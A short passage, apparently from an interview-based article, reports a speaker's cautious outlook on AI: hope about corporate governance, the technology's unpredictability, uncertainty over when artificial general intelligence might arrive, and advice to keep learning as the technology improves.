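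She was more cautious when asked where the conversation would be in a year. She was hopeful about governance, which she thought companies had begun to treat as normal, but called the technology "quite unpredictable". She said even leading experts could not predict whether or when artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of work, would arrive. She advised preparing for a very different world by trying to learn as fast as the technology improves.
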